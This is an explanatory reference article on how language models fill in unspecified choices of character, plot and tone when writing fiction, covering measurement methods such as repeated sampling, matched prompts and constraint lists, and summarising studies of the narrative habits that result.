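# Implicit authorial preferences in language models writing fiction with users

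## What is an unstated authorial preference in a language model?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people use them to write stories, scripts, roleplay and fan fiction. No request specifies every detail, so the model fills in what the user leaves out. When it repeatedly fills in the same kind of detail the same way, it has an unstated, or implicit, authorial preference.

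The request "Write me a short story about a locksmith" specifies a form, a rough length and an occupation, and leaves the rest open. The locksmith could be a man or a woman, twenty-four or seventy, named Piotr or Amara. The plot needs a motive, perhaps money or a daughter who has stopped answering the phone, and an obstacle. The story can end well, badly or without an answer, and its mood can be comic or bleak. It would also be a different story if the locksmith told it than if an omniscient narrator did.

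Narratology, the study of narrative structure, sorts such choices by level. Fabula is the events in chronological order, discourse is how the text presents them, and narration is who tells the story, to whom and from what position. The locksmith's motive and ending belong to the fabula, the mood belongs mostly to the discourse, and the "I" belongs to the narration. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) used these levels to sort 68 papers that apply narrative theory to language models, and found that almost none dealt with narration. There is therefore probably less evidence about the narrators that models default to than about their plots.

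Writers disagree about how much the choices a prompt leaves open matter. Ted Chiang, the science-fiction writer, argued in a 2024 *New Yorker* essay that a prompt contains very few choices, and that the countless small ones made during the writing matter as much as the large ones. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, a study of real ChatGPT conversations, reply that readers of some genres, including fan fiction, may care only about the large choices, such as who loves whom. Their reply addresses only the small choices, but a request like the one about the locksmith leaves the large ones open too.

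### How a model writes a story

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the context, which consists of the request and whatever the model has already written. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process.

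Suppose the story so far ends with "The locksmith's name was", and the model gives "Amara" a probability of 0.30, "Piotr" 0.02, and spreads the rest over thousands of other names. (The figures are invented.) About three stories in ten that reach this sentence will then have an Amara in them, although nobody wrote a rule about names. In symbols, with $w_t$ for the word at position $t$, the probability of a whole story is the product of all the single steps:

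$$P(\text{story}\mid\text{request})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid\text{request},\,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The chance of a happy ending is the sum of the probabilities of all the stories that end happily. The formula has no separate term for the ending, so a tendency towards happy endings is the combined effect of many small tendencies to choose particular words. Developers can use a setting called temperature to sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the model draws each word. At a low temperature, the model picks the most likely word nearly every time.

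Each word a model generates becomes part of the context for later words, so an accident can become a theme. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), a study of audio programmes from Google's NotebookLM, describes a case in which "xx" appeared in the generated speech. Every later word then depended on text containing "xx", and the likely continuation was a mystery, with something redacted or hidden.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, including published fiction. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Given the locksmith request, a base model may write the story, or it may add a second assignment about a baker, because such requests often appear in lists of exercises. It has still learned a good deal about how stories go. *Language Models Have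 Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes language models as containing "an inductively learned, implicit theory of narrative". This theory appears to centre on characters and their actions, though the evidence for this is still tentative.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) describes the method behind OpenAI's early assistants. The developer first trains the model on examples of good exchanges. It then trains a second model to judge which of several answers is better, and uses that model's scores as a reward signal that makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both stages change the model's probabilities, so either can lead it to favor some story choices over others.

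### A tilt, and four things that resemble it

An authorial preference is a regular tilt in a model's choices of character, plot or tone that the user did not ask for. "Tilt" implies a comparison. Let $p_M(f)$ be the share of a model's stories that have some feature $f$, and $p_R(f)$ the share in a reference distribution, such as stories by people who got the same request. The tilt is

$$p_M(f)-p_R(f)$$

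If 80 of a model's 100 locksmith stories end in a reconciliation, compared with 45 of 100 human ones, the tilt is 35 percentage points. Reconciliation is also the model's default, the choice it makes most often when the prompt leaves the matter open. If 80 of the human stories also ended that way, reconciliation would still be the default, but the tilt would be zero. "Regular" means that the tilt holds over many draws and over more than one request. "Preference" here describes a statistical pattern, not feelings or wants. Such tilts do exist. *StoryScope* (2026) compares more than 50,000 machine-written stories with human ones, and the machine stories cluster in one region of narrative choices while the human stories spread more widely.

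Lack of skill can look like a preference. For example, a user wants a mystery whose solution depends on the locksmith being left-handed, but in the last scene the locksmith picks the lock with her right hand. A model might often make this kind of mistake because it lost track of the detail, not because it prefers right-handed locksmiths. One way to check is to ask the model directly for what it seems to avoid. If it writes a convincing unhappy ending on request, inability does not explain its happy endings elsewhere. This check works less well for things a model can do only partly well, such as writing a narrator who lies to the reader, because lack of skill and preference may both make them rare.

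Obedience is harder to separate from preference, because requests imply more than they state. Suppose someone asks for a locksmith story to read to a four-year-old at bedtime, and in the model's story the locksmith finds the lost key and goes home to bed. The soft ending answers the request, even though the request doesn't mention endings. Gupta and colleagues describe a less clear, real case, in which a user asked for a time-travel story where Meredith Lexington meets her own mother as a teenager. In the model's version, Meredith's heart "skipped a beat" and her voice quivered. They judge the result clichéd and also pretty much what the user had asked for. That seems right about Meredith's astonishment, which the genre almost requires. It is less clear for the quivering voice, since a stunned daughter could just as well have laughed or said nothing.

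Content rules differ from authorial preferences. If a user asks for a bank robbery with working instructions for opening a particular make of safe, the story may cut from the parked van to the open vault because the developer has decided that its model should not give such instructions. They would be missing whatever the model's habits as a storyteller. A rule like this applies only to particular material, whereas a preference also affects scenes to which no rule could apply, such as a quarrel between two sisters over a shop. Training a model to follow a rule may also create a preference. If training against graphic violence also made the sisters' quarrel milder, that mildness would be a preference, whatever the developer had intended.

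Finally, chance can look like a preference. If a user asks for one story and gets a widowed locksmith called Elias, the name isn't evidence of a preference, since some name had to come up. Repetition is better evidence, because if twenty names were equally likely, three stories in a row would share a name only about once in 400 tries. The most prolific fiction user whom Gupta and colleagues found sent the model the same scene, or a near copy of it, thousands of times. The scene broke off as a character went into labour two months early. In the continuation they print, paramedics arrive and the baby is healthy. That ending is equally consistent with chance and a preference for happy endings, and only a tally of the endings would tell the two apart.

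### The author a reader infers

The critic Wayne Booth introduced the term "implied author" in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961) for the picture of the author that a reader infers from the choices in a text. The implied author is distinct from both the narrator and the living writer. For example, a novelist who is mean in life may come across as generous in their books. *Implied Author* (2013), an entry in the *Living Handbook of Narratology*, quotes Booth's description of the implied author as embodying a work's "core norms and choices".

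Booth wanted to judge the moral outlook of novels, but many critics of his day considered it a fallacy to read a work through its author's intentions. His concept of the implied author, an author located inside the text, let him make these judgments anyway. Kindt and Müller, in *The "Implied Author"*, think the concept is unclear because it mixes description of a text (its plot, its characters) with interpretation of what the text means, so that interpretation can be mistaken for description. Their criticism also applies to machine fiction. If 80 of a model's 100 stories end in reconciliation, that count describes the stories but does not establish the interpretation that the model is an optimist.

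Part of the idea of an implied author applies easily to a model, because the writer need not have intended the self that readers infer. Maziarczyk, a literary scholar, paraphrases Booth's definition as a second self that the writer creates "consciously or not", and the *Handbook* entry treats this image as a by-product of making the work. Booth later used the term "career author" for what a writer's implied authors have in common across different works. The career author is the closer analogue of a model's authorial preference, since a single story cannot reveal either.

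*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) points out that no particular individual or group stands behind a model's text, and compares the situation to very old texts that merge the work of several people. Readers tend to imagine an author anyway. On the podcast Project Narrative (2025), the narrative theorists Jim Phelan and Stefan Iversen discussed a story that an OpenAI model wrote from a one-line prompt for metafiction about AI and grief. Iversen thought it had the structure of a narrative, with events connected over time, but felt it lacked a reason for being told. People tell stories to accomplish something, and Phelan said that in human storytelling this purpose determines the structure.

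The same story shows how asking a model about its choices can mislead. Its narrator, an AI, says it named the heroine Mila because "that name, in my training data, usually comes with soft flourishes". The model produced this apparent admission of a preference the same way it produced the rest of the story, by drawing likely words. In metafiction about an AI, such a sentence is likely whether or not it is true.

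A model also differs from a novelist in that a user can request a different implied author each time. To test whether such requests work, Hamilton asked three OpenAI models for stories by authors of varying education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, collecting 4,374 stories, one for each combination of model and prompt. The newest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, kept reusing a small set of material, including the names Amara, Rachel and Mary, whichever author he requested. The models are old and Hamilton doesn't report how often the names appeared, so the result is best treated as preliminary. It does suggest that a career author can persist even when users request different implied authors.

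### How often people leave the choices to a model

The best public evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that Gupta and colleagues searched for fiction. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected the conversations by offering two free chatbots, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. Gupta and colleagues used a subset of 573,453 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They had another model label each conversation and checked its labels against 300 conversations they had read themselves. Of the conversations the model labeled as fiction, 97% were fiction, and it found 94% of all the fiction.

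By this method, users asked for fiction in 34% of the conversations, with fiction broadly defined to include roleplay, erotica and "what if" questions about existing characters. About half of the fiction was fan fiction. However, 2% of the fiction users accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user lowers the share to 7.1%, which is a better estimate of how many people ask for fiction. Neither number applies directly to ChatGPT's general public, because the site required no account and probably drew technically minded users, and perhaps also people who wanted to test the limits on explicit content.

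Few of these users write eight-word requests, and the median opening prompt is 103 words long. One of the Meredith Lexington prompts has 182 words and specifies the plot, the school and the purchase of a scarf. Its only instruction about speech was "Add some dialogues", and the model answered with 679 words. A detailed prompt leaves the model less to decide, but this evidence suggests that a good deal remains.

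Some heavy users, such as Meredith's creator, are "story cyclers", who ask for version after version of one story and then move to another. Others are "infinite story demanders", who stay with the same story, sometimes for months. Among people with at least two fiction conversations, the average user repeated or nearly repeated an opening prompt about 42% of the time, and the ten most prolific did so 85% of the time. Gupta and colleagues suspect that many users simply enjoy the variations, though they did not interview anyone. They also see signs of "re-rolling", a gaming term for starting again until a good result comes up. The user with the labour scene would send one prompt repeatedly and then paste part of a reply into the next version, presumably because they liked that reply.

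## How can such a preference be detected?

To detect an authorial preference, researchers collect many choices from the same model. They do this in four ways: sending one open prompt many times, comparing the model's stories with stories from another source, changing one detail of a prompt to see what else changes, and having the model choose from a list of story options instead of writing a story. A result from one method often fails to carry over to another.

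### Sampling one prompt many times

A writer can run the simplest test at home. She sends "Write me a short story about a locksmith" twenty times, each time in a new conversation so that no earlier story is in the context, and counts the endings. Suppose 14 of the 20 stories end in a reconciliation. The observed rate is 70%, but another twenty stories would probably give a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of stories and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

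$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 14 out of 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Reconciliation is common for this prompt, but the writer can't quite conclude that most of the model's locksmith stories end that way. With 140 reconciliations in 200 stories, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

Endings that never appear need the same caution. Suppose none of the twenty locksmiths goes to prison. If the model's true rate of prison endings were $r$, the probability of seeing none in twenty stories would be $(1-r)^{20}$, which is still 5% when $r$ is about 14%. The model could therefore be writing a prison ending for about one story in seven. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the writer would need about 300 stories with no prison endings.

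It helps to decide what counts as a reconciliation before reading the stories. Patterns noticed only while reading deserve some suspicion, because a story has dozens of features and a few will repeat by chance. Twenty new stories are a fair test of such a pattern.

A large batch of stories from one request shows only how the model responds to that request. Reconciliations in stories about locksmiths, for example, may come from the topic, since such stories are often about closed doors. To test a wider range of requests, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* uses 90 topics, each in five wordings such as "Write" and "Give me". Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, collected 20 stories for each of ten prompts from every model they tested. They treat the ten prompts, rather than the 200 stories, as the sample size because stories from the same prompt resemble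 one another. With 200 stories in total, fifty prompts with four stories each would therefore usually reveal more about a model's general habits than ten prompts with twenty each. Neither plan covers stories that a person and a model write in turns, which require separate measures of influence.

### Comparing with other writers' choices

Repeated sampling shows a model's default, but measuring its tilt also requires a reference distribution. If 45% of people given the locksmith prompt wrote a reconciliation, and the model wrote one in 14 of 20 samples (70%), the tilt would be 25 percentage points. If we treat the human rate as exact, the Wilson interval for the tilt runs from 3 to 40 points.

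Whether a model seems to have a preference depends heavily on whose stories its own are compared with. Almost any model that writes bedtime stories would seem to strongly favour happy endings when compared with literary magazine fiction, but the same stories might show no such tilt when compared with picture books. The human writers should also receive the same prompt as the model, since writers who choose their own subjects may choose ones that suit sad endings. Large comparisons with human stories, such as StoryScope, are informative only to the extent that the human stories answer the same kind of request.

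What a user asks for can also serve as the point of comparison. Suppose 80% of a model's stories have tidy endings, a user wants none, and after an instruction to that effect the rate falls to 50%. The share of the gap closed is the change in rate divided by the change asked for. With $p_0$ for the rate before the instruction, $p_1$ for the rate after it and $p^*$ for the rate the user wants, it is

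$$\frac{p_0-p_1}{p_0-p^*}=\frac{80-50}{80-0}=37.5\%$$

A share of 100% means the instruction closed the gap completely, zero means it had no effect, and a negative share means it widened the gap. If the user had wanted tidy endings in one story out of five, the same fall would have closed half the gap. The names "tilt" and "share of the gap closed" are this reference's own, and neither measure is standard in the field.

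Small samples affect the second measure even more than the first, because it depends on two uncertain rates. In the example, tidy endings fell from 16 in 20 stories before the instruction to 10 in 20 after it. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives an interval for the drop that runs from less than 1 to about 53 percentage points, so the instruction might have closed two-thirds of the gap or hardly any of it.

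### Changing one detail of the prompt

With matched prompts, researchers don't need a human reference, because they compare two sets of stories from the same model. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. Each prompt specified the storyteller (one of 12 roles, such as mother or uncle), the country the family came from (one of 35) and whether the child was a daughter or a son. The team planned five stories for every combination, 67,200 in total, and kept 62,873 after removing refusals and failed outputs.

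They then counted words from published dictionaries, including one for agency (roughly, the vocabulary of pursuing goals) and one for communion (the vocabulary of caring and belonging). Stories for sons had 34.88 agency words per thousand, compared with 32.14 for daughters, and 46.00 communion words per thousand, compared with 49.33. After the team adjusted for model, narrator and country, sons' stories had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than daughters' stories. The differences had the same direction for all 35 countries when the team pooled the models.

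These differences are real but small. The agency difference is less than half a word per 150-word story, so no parent could notice it in one story. It can also disappear in a sample of hundreds of prompts. For GPT-4.1, the agency difference was close to zero and changed sign across the five repeats of that size, while the communion difference always had the same sign. A researcher who ran only one repeat could have reported an agency difference in either direction. The largest percentage in the results, 112% more career words for sons, is based on only 320 words in the whole collection.

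A matched comparison works well for finding what one detail changes, but it cannot detect a preference that both versions share. If 95% of the stories end happily whether the character is a daughter or a son, the difference is zero despite the strong tendency toward happy endings. A difference between the versions also doesn't show which one departs from what people write, or whether people's stories would differ less. Muthukumarana and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that models exaggerate the pattern in human stories.

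Detecting a preference also requires deciding whether the user asked for the change in the story. A parent who mentions a daughter might conceivably want a gentler story. But Muthukumarana and colleagues treat a systematic difference as a problem because the word "daughter" gives no information about whether the child prefers astronomy or caring for animals. That seems reasonable for a detail like the child's gender, but less so for the child's age, which a storyteller should take into account.

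### Choosing from a list

In the last design, the researcher gives the model a list of options and records what it picks, without asking it to write a story. This separates what the model selects from how well it writes, which is difficult to do with finished stories. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Style over Story* to study planning choices in fiction.

They wrote 200 "constraints", short instructions for a story, with 50 for each of four elements: event, style, character and setting. One event constraint has a character return home after years abroad in search of peace, and one style constraint calls for an unreliable first-person narrator. In the main version of the task, a model saw all 200 in random order without labels and had to pick the 20 most useful for planning a single story, giving a reason for each. Four other versions varied whether the model saw the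 labels, how many constraints it could pick, and whether it had to take a fixed number from each element.

The team tested six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba under three types of instruction. The basic type had no particular emphasis, the second emphasized quality, and the third emphasized creativity and unconventional choices. One round through all five versions took 11 runs, because two of the versions handled the four elements separately. The team did 30 such rounds for each pairing of model and instruction, then added 160 runs of the main version:

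$$6\times3\times(11\times30+160)=8{,}820\text{ runs}$$

The main result comes from the 2,880 added runs. Models picked style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints (95% interval 1.74 to 1.82) and setting constraints 1.28 times as often. They picked character and event constraints about equally often. These ratios work out to roughly seven style constraints, five setting constraints, and four each for event and character, whereas random picking would average five of each.

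The type of instruction did not significantly affect how often models picked style, but it did affect the other elements. Compared with the basic instruction, the creativity instruction reduced event picks by 19% and character picks by 29%, and raised setting picks by 36%. Many of the added settings were surreal or otherwise unrealistic. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models treat unusual settings, rather than new kinds of plot or character, as a sign of creativity. The evidence fits this reading, but it would also fit if the models took "experimental" as a request for strange places.

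Models might pick style constraints because they are easy to carry out. To test this, the team asked GPT-4.1, which favored style the most of the six models, to pick the constraints that would be easiest to carry out, and separately those that would make a better story. It picked style most often both times, but the rate was 11% lower when it was asked for the easiest constraints. This is decent evidence that ease does not explain the preference, at least for GPT-4.1.

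Another possible explanation is that style constraints fit together better. Many of the event constraints are very specific, such as a space station where gravity responds to emotions, while a constraint asking for a calm mood and clear language suits almost any story. A planner who has to fit 20 constraints into one story has good reason to choose flexible ones, so a list with vaguer events might have given a ratio well below 1.78. In the terms used here, 1.78 describes a default. The study had no human participants, so nobody knows whether human planners given the same list would favor either kind of constraint.

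The list of constraints may also affect results within a category. Within style, models picked tone and mood most often and rarely chose to imitate a named author. The imitation constraints are four or five words long ("Write like Virginia Woolf"), while most of the others run to 15 or 20. The models may have avoided the imitation constraints because they were short and gave little to plan with.

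*Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, measured how much a model's picks vary between runs. It used Jaccard similarity, the number of constraints that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. Under the basic instruction, GPT-5 averaged 0.31, so two runs shared about nine of their 20 picks. Qwen averaged 0.08, or about three shared picks, when two random selections would share two on average. GPT-5 never picked 77 of the 200 constraints in 160 runs, whereas Qwen picked every one at least once. The claim that language models prefer style therefore describes an average, and Qwen has barely any preference for particular constraints.

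Measuring consistency also reveals little about what a model prefers. When Jung and colleagues told GPT-5 to write as an optimist or as a pessimist, its picks were about equally consistent in both roles but came from quite different parts of the list.

### Order, wording and forced answers

A model's answer can depend on where an option appears. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran forced-choice experiments with 20 models and found large position biases in several of them. They randomized the order and estimated the bias separately so that it would not distort the rankings. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed every pair of stories in both orders and averaged the results. Jung and colleagues shuffled the list for every run, which serves the same purpose. A writer who offers a chatbot two endings can at least check for this bias by asking again with the endings swapped.

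Changing a single word in the question can affect a model's answer more than changing the order of the options. Nik Khah and Bahreini gave models a story and a scrambled version of the same words, then asked which was more creative. Two base models chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time. One of the models with post-training chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, but when asked which was better, it chose the real story 88% of the time. The researchers think it took "creative" to mean unusual, whether or not the text made sense. A model's choice of the "most creative" ending may therefore reflect how it interprets the word, not which ending it prefers.

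Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models facing moral dilemmas answer "equal" or "depends", and reports how often they do. A story test could do the same. If a model calls a reunion and a parting equally good but picks the reunion when it has to choose, the forced answer exaggerates how much the ending matters to the model.

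Even a stable choice may not reveal which feature of an option drove it. A model that picks Amara over Piotr might favor women's names, names that end in a vowel, or names that its training text associates with heroines. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) faces this problem with names, numbers and cities, whose features often occur together. Statistical models can try to separate the features' effects, but they may favor whichever feature best predicts the choice, even if another caused it. A better test would apply the matched-prompt idea to a list by offering names that differ in only one respect.

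### Who does the counting

Researchers can't closely read 60,000 stories, so they count dictionary words or use another model as the annotator. Muthukumarana and colleagues checked both methods against three human readers on 50 pairs of stories. The readers agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.76 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Word counts correlated reasonably well with the readers' judgments for communion (0.67), but much less for agency (0.25) and ability (0.04). The finding that sons get more agency words is therefore only weak evidence about what the characters do, though it is strong evidence about vocabulary. A GPT model's scores for the same pairs matched the readers' only weakly, at 0.18 to 0.36 on a similar scale.

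Models seem to judge stories more reliably when the question is narrow. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, two models rated how story-like a text was, and their ratings correlated with human labels at 0.83 or higher. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tests an automatic scorer of story similarity. On sets of two human stories and one machine story, the scorer agreed with people 72.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 81.8% when GPT-5 first reduced each story to its theme, course of action and outcome, perhaps because that removed distracting differences in style. These results support Liu and colleagues' advice to measure individual narrative attributes instead of looking for one benchmark of narrative quality.

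If an annotator mistakes open endings for tidy ones equally often in human and machine stories, the measured difference between them will be too small. If it makes this mistake more often in one kind of story, it can produce a difference that doesn't exist. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the second kind of error. Human evaluators found human and machine stories largely indistinguishable in quality, with significant differences on only two of 11 dimensions, but a model judge systematically favored the machine stories. A study that uses a model to compare the two should therefore check its labels against human readers separately for each kind of story, because a single overall accuracy figure could hide the problem.

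### Do choices from a list predict written stories?

Jung and colleagues treat a model's selection of constraints as a proxy for its preferences when writing. They note that selection may also reflect the model's abilities or its safety training, and they leave open how the preferences appear in stories. Research that measures the same thing through both selection and writing gives some reason to doubt the proxy.

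In *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted a multiple-choice test of stereotypes for fiction. In one item, a man and a woman both leave graduate school. One plans to marry and adopt children, and the other has a chance to work for an uncle. The model continues the story, and GPT-4 then reads the result to identify who did what. In the multiple-choice version, the model has too little information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". Across ten models, bias scores on the questions had no clear relation to bias scores in the stories in English, and a slightly negative one in Korean. Within a model family, the more capable models tended to look less biased on the questions and more biased in the stories. They may have learned to answer "unknown" to such questions, which they have less occasion to do in a story.

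*Bias in Language Models* (2024) found a similar result when it compared short bias tests with longer writing tasks, including bedtime stories, for seven models. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was also least biased in the longer texts only as often as chance would predict. Both studies are about stereotypes, and seven or ten models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. Still, the results make it risky to assume that choices about plot or mood in short tests carry over to longer writing.

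In the closest test with fiction, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through the stages of their training. At each stage, the model wrote short stories and also judged which of two stories was better. The researchers measured a story's predictability by how well another model could anticipate each next token. After post-training, OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. As judges, the models' preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point at best estimate, though the data are consistent with growth of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most. Someone who studied only the judgments would have missed most of the change in the writing. The test measured predictable wording, which is not the same as a predictable plot, and both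 families have only seven billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

Some evidence suggests that what models write unprompted is related to what they choose to answer. Wang and colleagues let models write about anything they liked, then used a model to construct questions that would elicit similar text. They mixed these with real questions from Quora and had 20 models choose between them, knowing they would have to answer the ones they chose. Nearly every model favored the questions based on free writing, often by a wide margin. But the models also favored well-written questions in general, and an automatic pipeline had written the ones they liked best, so part of the effect may be a preference for polished wording. The free writing also consisted of essays, so it may be weak evidence about fiction.

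Consistent choices are also not enough to establish a preference. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings based on some of a model's choices among religions, animals, countries and policies predicted its other choices with 94% accuracy on average. But the paper reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behavior in experiments.

None of these studies compares the story options a model picks from a list with how often the same options appear in the stories it writes. The 200 constraints would make this fairly easy to test. The same six models would write several hundred stories from open prompts, and human readers would mark which constraints a sample of the stories satisfied. Without that experiment, the figure of 1.78 is evidence about how models plan when given a list. A count of actual endings should be much better evidence of what a user who asks for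 a locksmith story will get.

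## What do models choose when the user leaves the story open?

Language models fill in open stories in fairly consistent ways. They tend to write one line of events in chronological order, and the narrator often states the theme outright. They convey fear and grief through physical sensations such as tight chests and cold sweat. The main character usually changes, and the ending usually settles what becomes of them. The evidence comes from models that wrote whole stories from a single request, with no user taking part in the writing.

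### Plot and theme

The most thorough comparison is *StoryScope*, which pairs published short stories with machine-written versions of the same premise. The team took 10,272 stories from anthologies and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each one and write a prompt of at most 120 words that could have produced it. Five models that were current in early 2026 then wrote a story from each prompt: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Counting the originals and excluding 24 refusals, this gave 61,608 stories, which average about 4,750 words.

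To decide what to count, the team had GPT-5.1 compare outlines of 600 of the stories and propose questions that would distinguish the six versions. The team then merged near-duplicates, which left 304 narrative features. Each is a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the protagonist's choice or an outside event resolves the plot. Gemini 3 Flash then answered the questions for every story. On a sample of 12 stories, its answers agreed with those of two human readers at 0.84 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two readers agreed with each other at 0.74.

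The team next trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to separate human from machine stories using only these answers. They scored it with a measure called macro-F1. For each group, the F1 score combines precision $P$ (of the stories the program puts in the group, the share that belong there) with recall $R$ (of the stories that belong in the group, the share the program finds):

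$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for human and machine stories. Machine stories outnumber human ones five to one, so a program that labeled every story machine-written would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 45%.

The classifier scored 93.2% using 257 features of story construction and none of style. It scored 96.0% with the style features added, 85.8% with style features alone, and 84.8% with only 30 well-chosen features of construction. Three programs that the team trained on the raw text scored above 99%, so wording is still the most reliable clue for a program that has seen similar stories. Binoculars, a ready-made detector without such training, scored only 55.9%. The narrative choices also differ consistently enough for a program to recognize them without seeing the prose.

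A high score does not require any single large difference, because the classifier combines many small clues. The main gaps are these, with the five models averaged:

| Feature of the story | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion shown mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Emotion mainly named outright | 29% | 8% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters debate philosophical questions | 34% | 59% |
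| Protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| Names other texts or authors explicitly | 47% | 24% |

People usually write plots without subplots, and models do so more often, by 22 percentage points. Most of the human stories treat the main character's choices as morally mixed, while most of the models' stories do not. This comparison concerns protagonists whose morals the prompt left open, not cases where a model was asked to play a villain. Human stories also move around in time slightly more, scoring 2.40 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.12 for the models' stories.

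The table makes the stories as a whole look more different than they are. The team chose these features partly because models and people differed on them by at least 20 percentage points, or 0.2 of a point on a rating scale, so the table leaves out features on which they behave alike.

Some of the gap in stated themes may also come from the prompts, because Gemini was instructed to convey each story's essence, theme or style in them. One prompt describes a story in which a police case challenges a scientist's academic detachment, "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model that closes with the scientist reflecting on the living and the dead is following the prompt, which the human author never saw. The same problem affects the figure for endings in which a character reaches an inner understanding. Stories written by people from these same prompts would be a fairer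 comparison, and several of the gaps might well shrink.

Story length could partly explain the gap in subplots. GPT-5.4 and Claude wrote slightly longer stories than the human authors on average, but the other three models wrote about half as many words as the prompts requested, which leaves less room for a second storyline. When the team tested the classifier on a subset of stories with matching lengths, it again scored 93.2%. That test covered all the features together, so it doesn't rule out an effect of length on subplots.

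The human stories had also been chosen by editors, and some are classics by writers such as Poe and Dickens. A user who writes fan fiction may make quite different choices. The percentages in the table therefore show how the models' choices differ from those in published fiction, and the difference from what users would have written could be larger or smaller.

### Tone

The largest gap in the table is in how stories convey feeling. A human author might write that a character felt afraid, while a model tends to describe her chest tightening and the lamplight dimming. *StoryScope* counts this as a narrative feature, although many readers would call it style. If it is style, the claim that the classifier works without style is weaker, but probably not by much, since the signal is spread across many features. When the team removed all the features about characters, including this one, the score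 fell by only 1.2 points.

Models also emphasize surroundings heavily. Smell is one of the main senses in 82% of the machine stories and 57% of the human ones, and the machine settings mirror the characters' moods more closely. This fits loosely with Jung and colleagues' finding that models planning a story pick setting instructions more often than event instructions.

Writers often try to make machine fiction sound more human by cutting its clichés. To test how much this changes, the team had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories, with 25 examples from professional writers as a guide. Gemini rewrote passages with any of seven kinds of fault, including cliché, purple prose and redundant exposition. The classifier's score for these stories fell from 95.5% to 93.9%. Such a small drop is unsurprising for plot, because rewording a passage doesn't add a subplot or move a scene. It is less expected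 for stated themes, since cutting redundant exposition should remove some of the narrator's lessons. The score covers all the features at once, though, so a few could have changed without affecting it much. The test also used only one model, as both author and editor.

Mood seems to vary more than these habits do. Gemini 3 Flash set 88% of its stories in surroundings annotated as bleak and oppressive. Stories by gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, had almost the opposite mood, though it was given much shorter requests.

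### The same plot for different countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) prompted gpt-4o-mini with "Write a 1500 word potential American story", then replaced "American" with the adjective for each of 235 other countries and territories. They collected 50 stories per prompt, 11,800 in total. The model is a small one from 2024, and the study had not yet been peer reviewed when they published it in July 2025, so it is best read as an earlier result.

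Most of the American stories have the same plot. A woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in the city. An old neighbour or a childhood friend tells her that the town is in trouble, perhaps because of a drought or a developer who wants to knock down the old buildings. She organizes a community event, the town recovers its pride, and she stays as an artist, a writer or a community organizer.

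The stories for other countries have different settings but much of the same plot. In the Norwegian ones, a girl from a small village meets spirits in the forest who warn her of a threat to the village or to nature, and she too usually brings the community together. In one Ghanaian story, smartphones and the lure of the city have made the young people forget their traditions, so the protagonist puts on a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. Some of the Indian stories begin instead with a character who wants to leave the village for an education, but many of these characters come back. Romance is almost absent throughout, and conflicts tend to be minor.

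Rettberg and Wigers call this a narrative bias, separate from the more familiar stereotypes about what people in a country look like or do. It could partly come from models following the request, which specifies only a nationality. A human writer might also decide that the story should be about national heritage. That would explain the olive trees and the fjords, but not why the heritage is so often fading and why an organized event so often rescues it.

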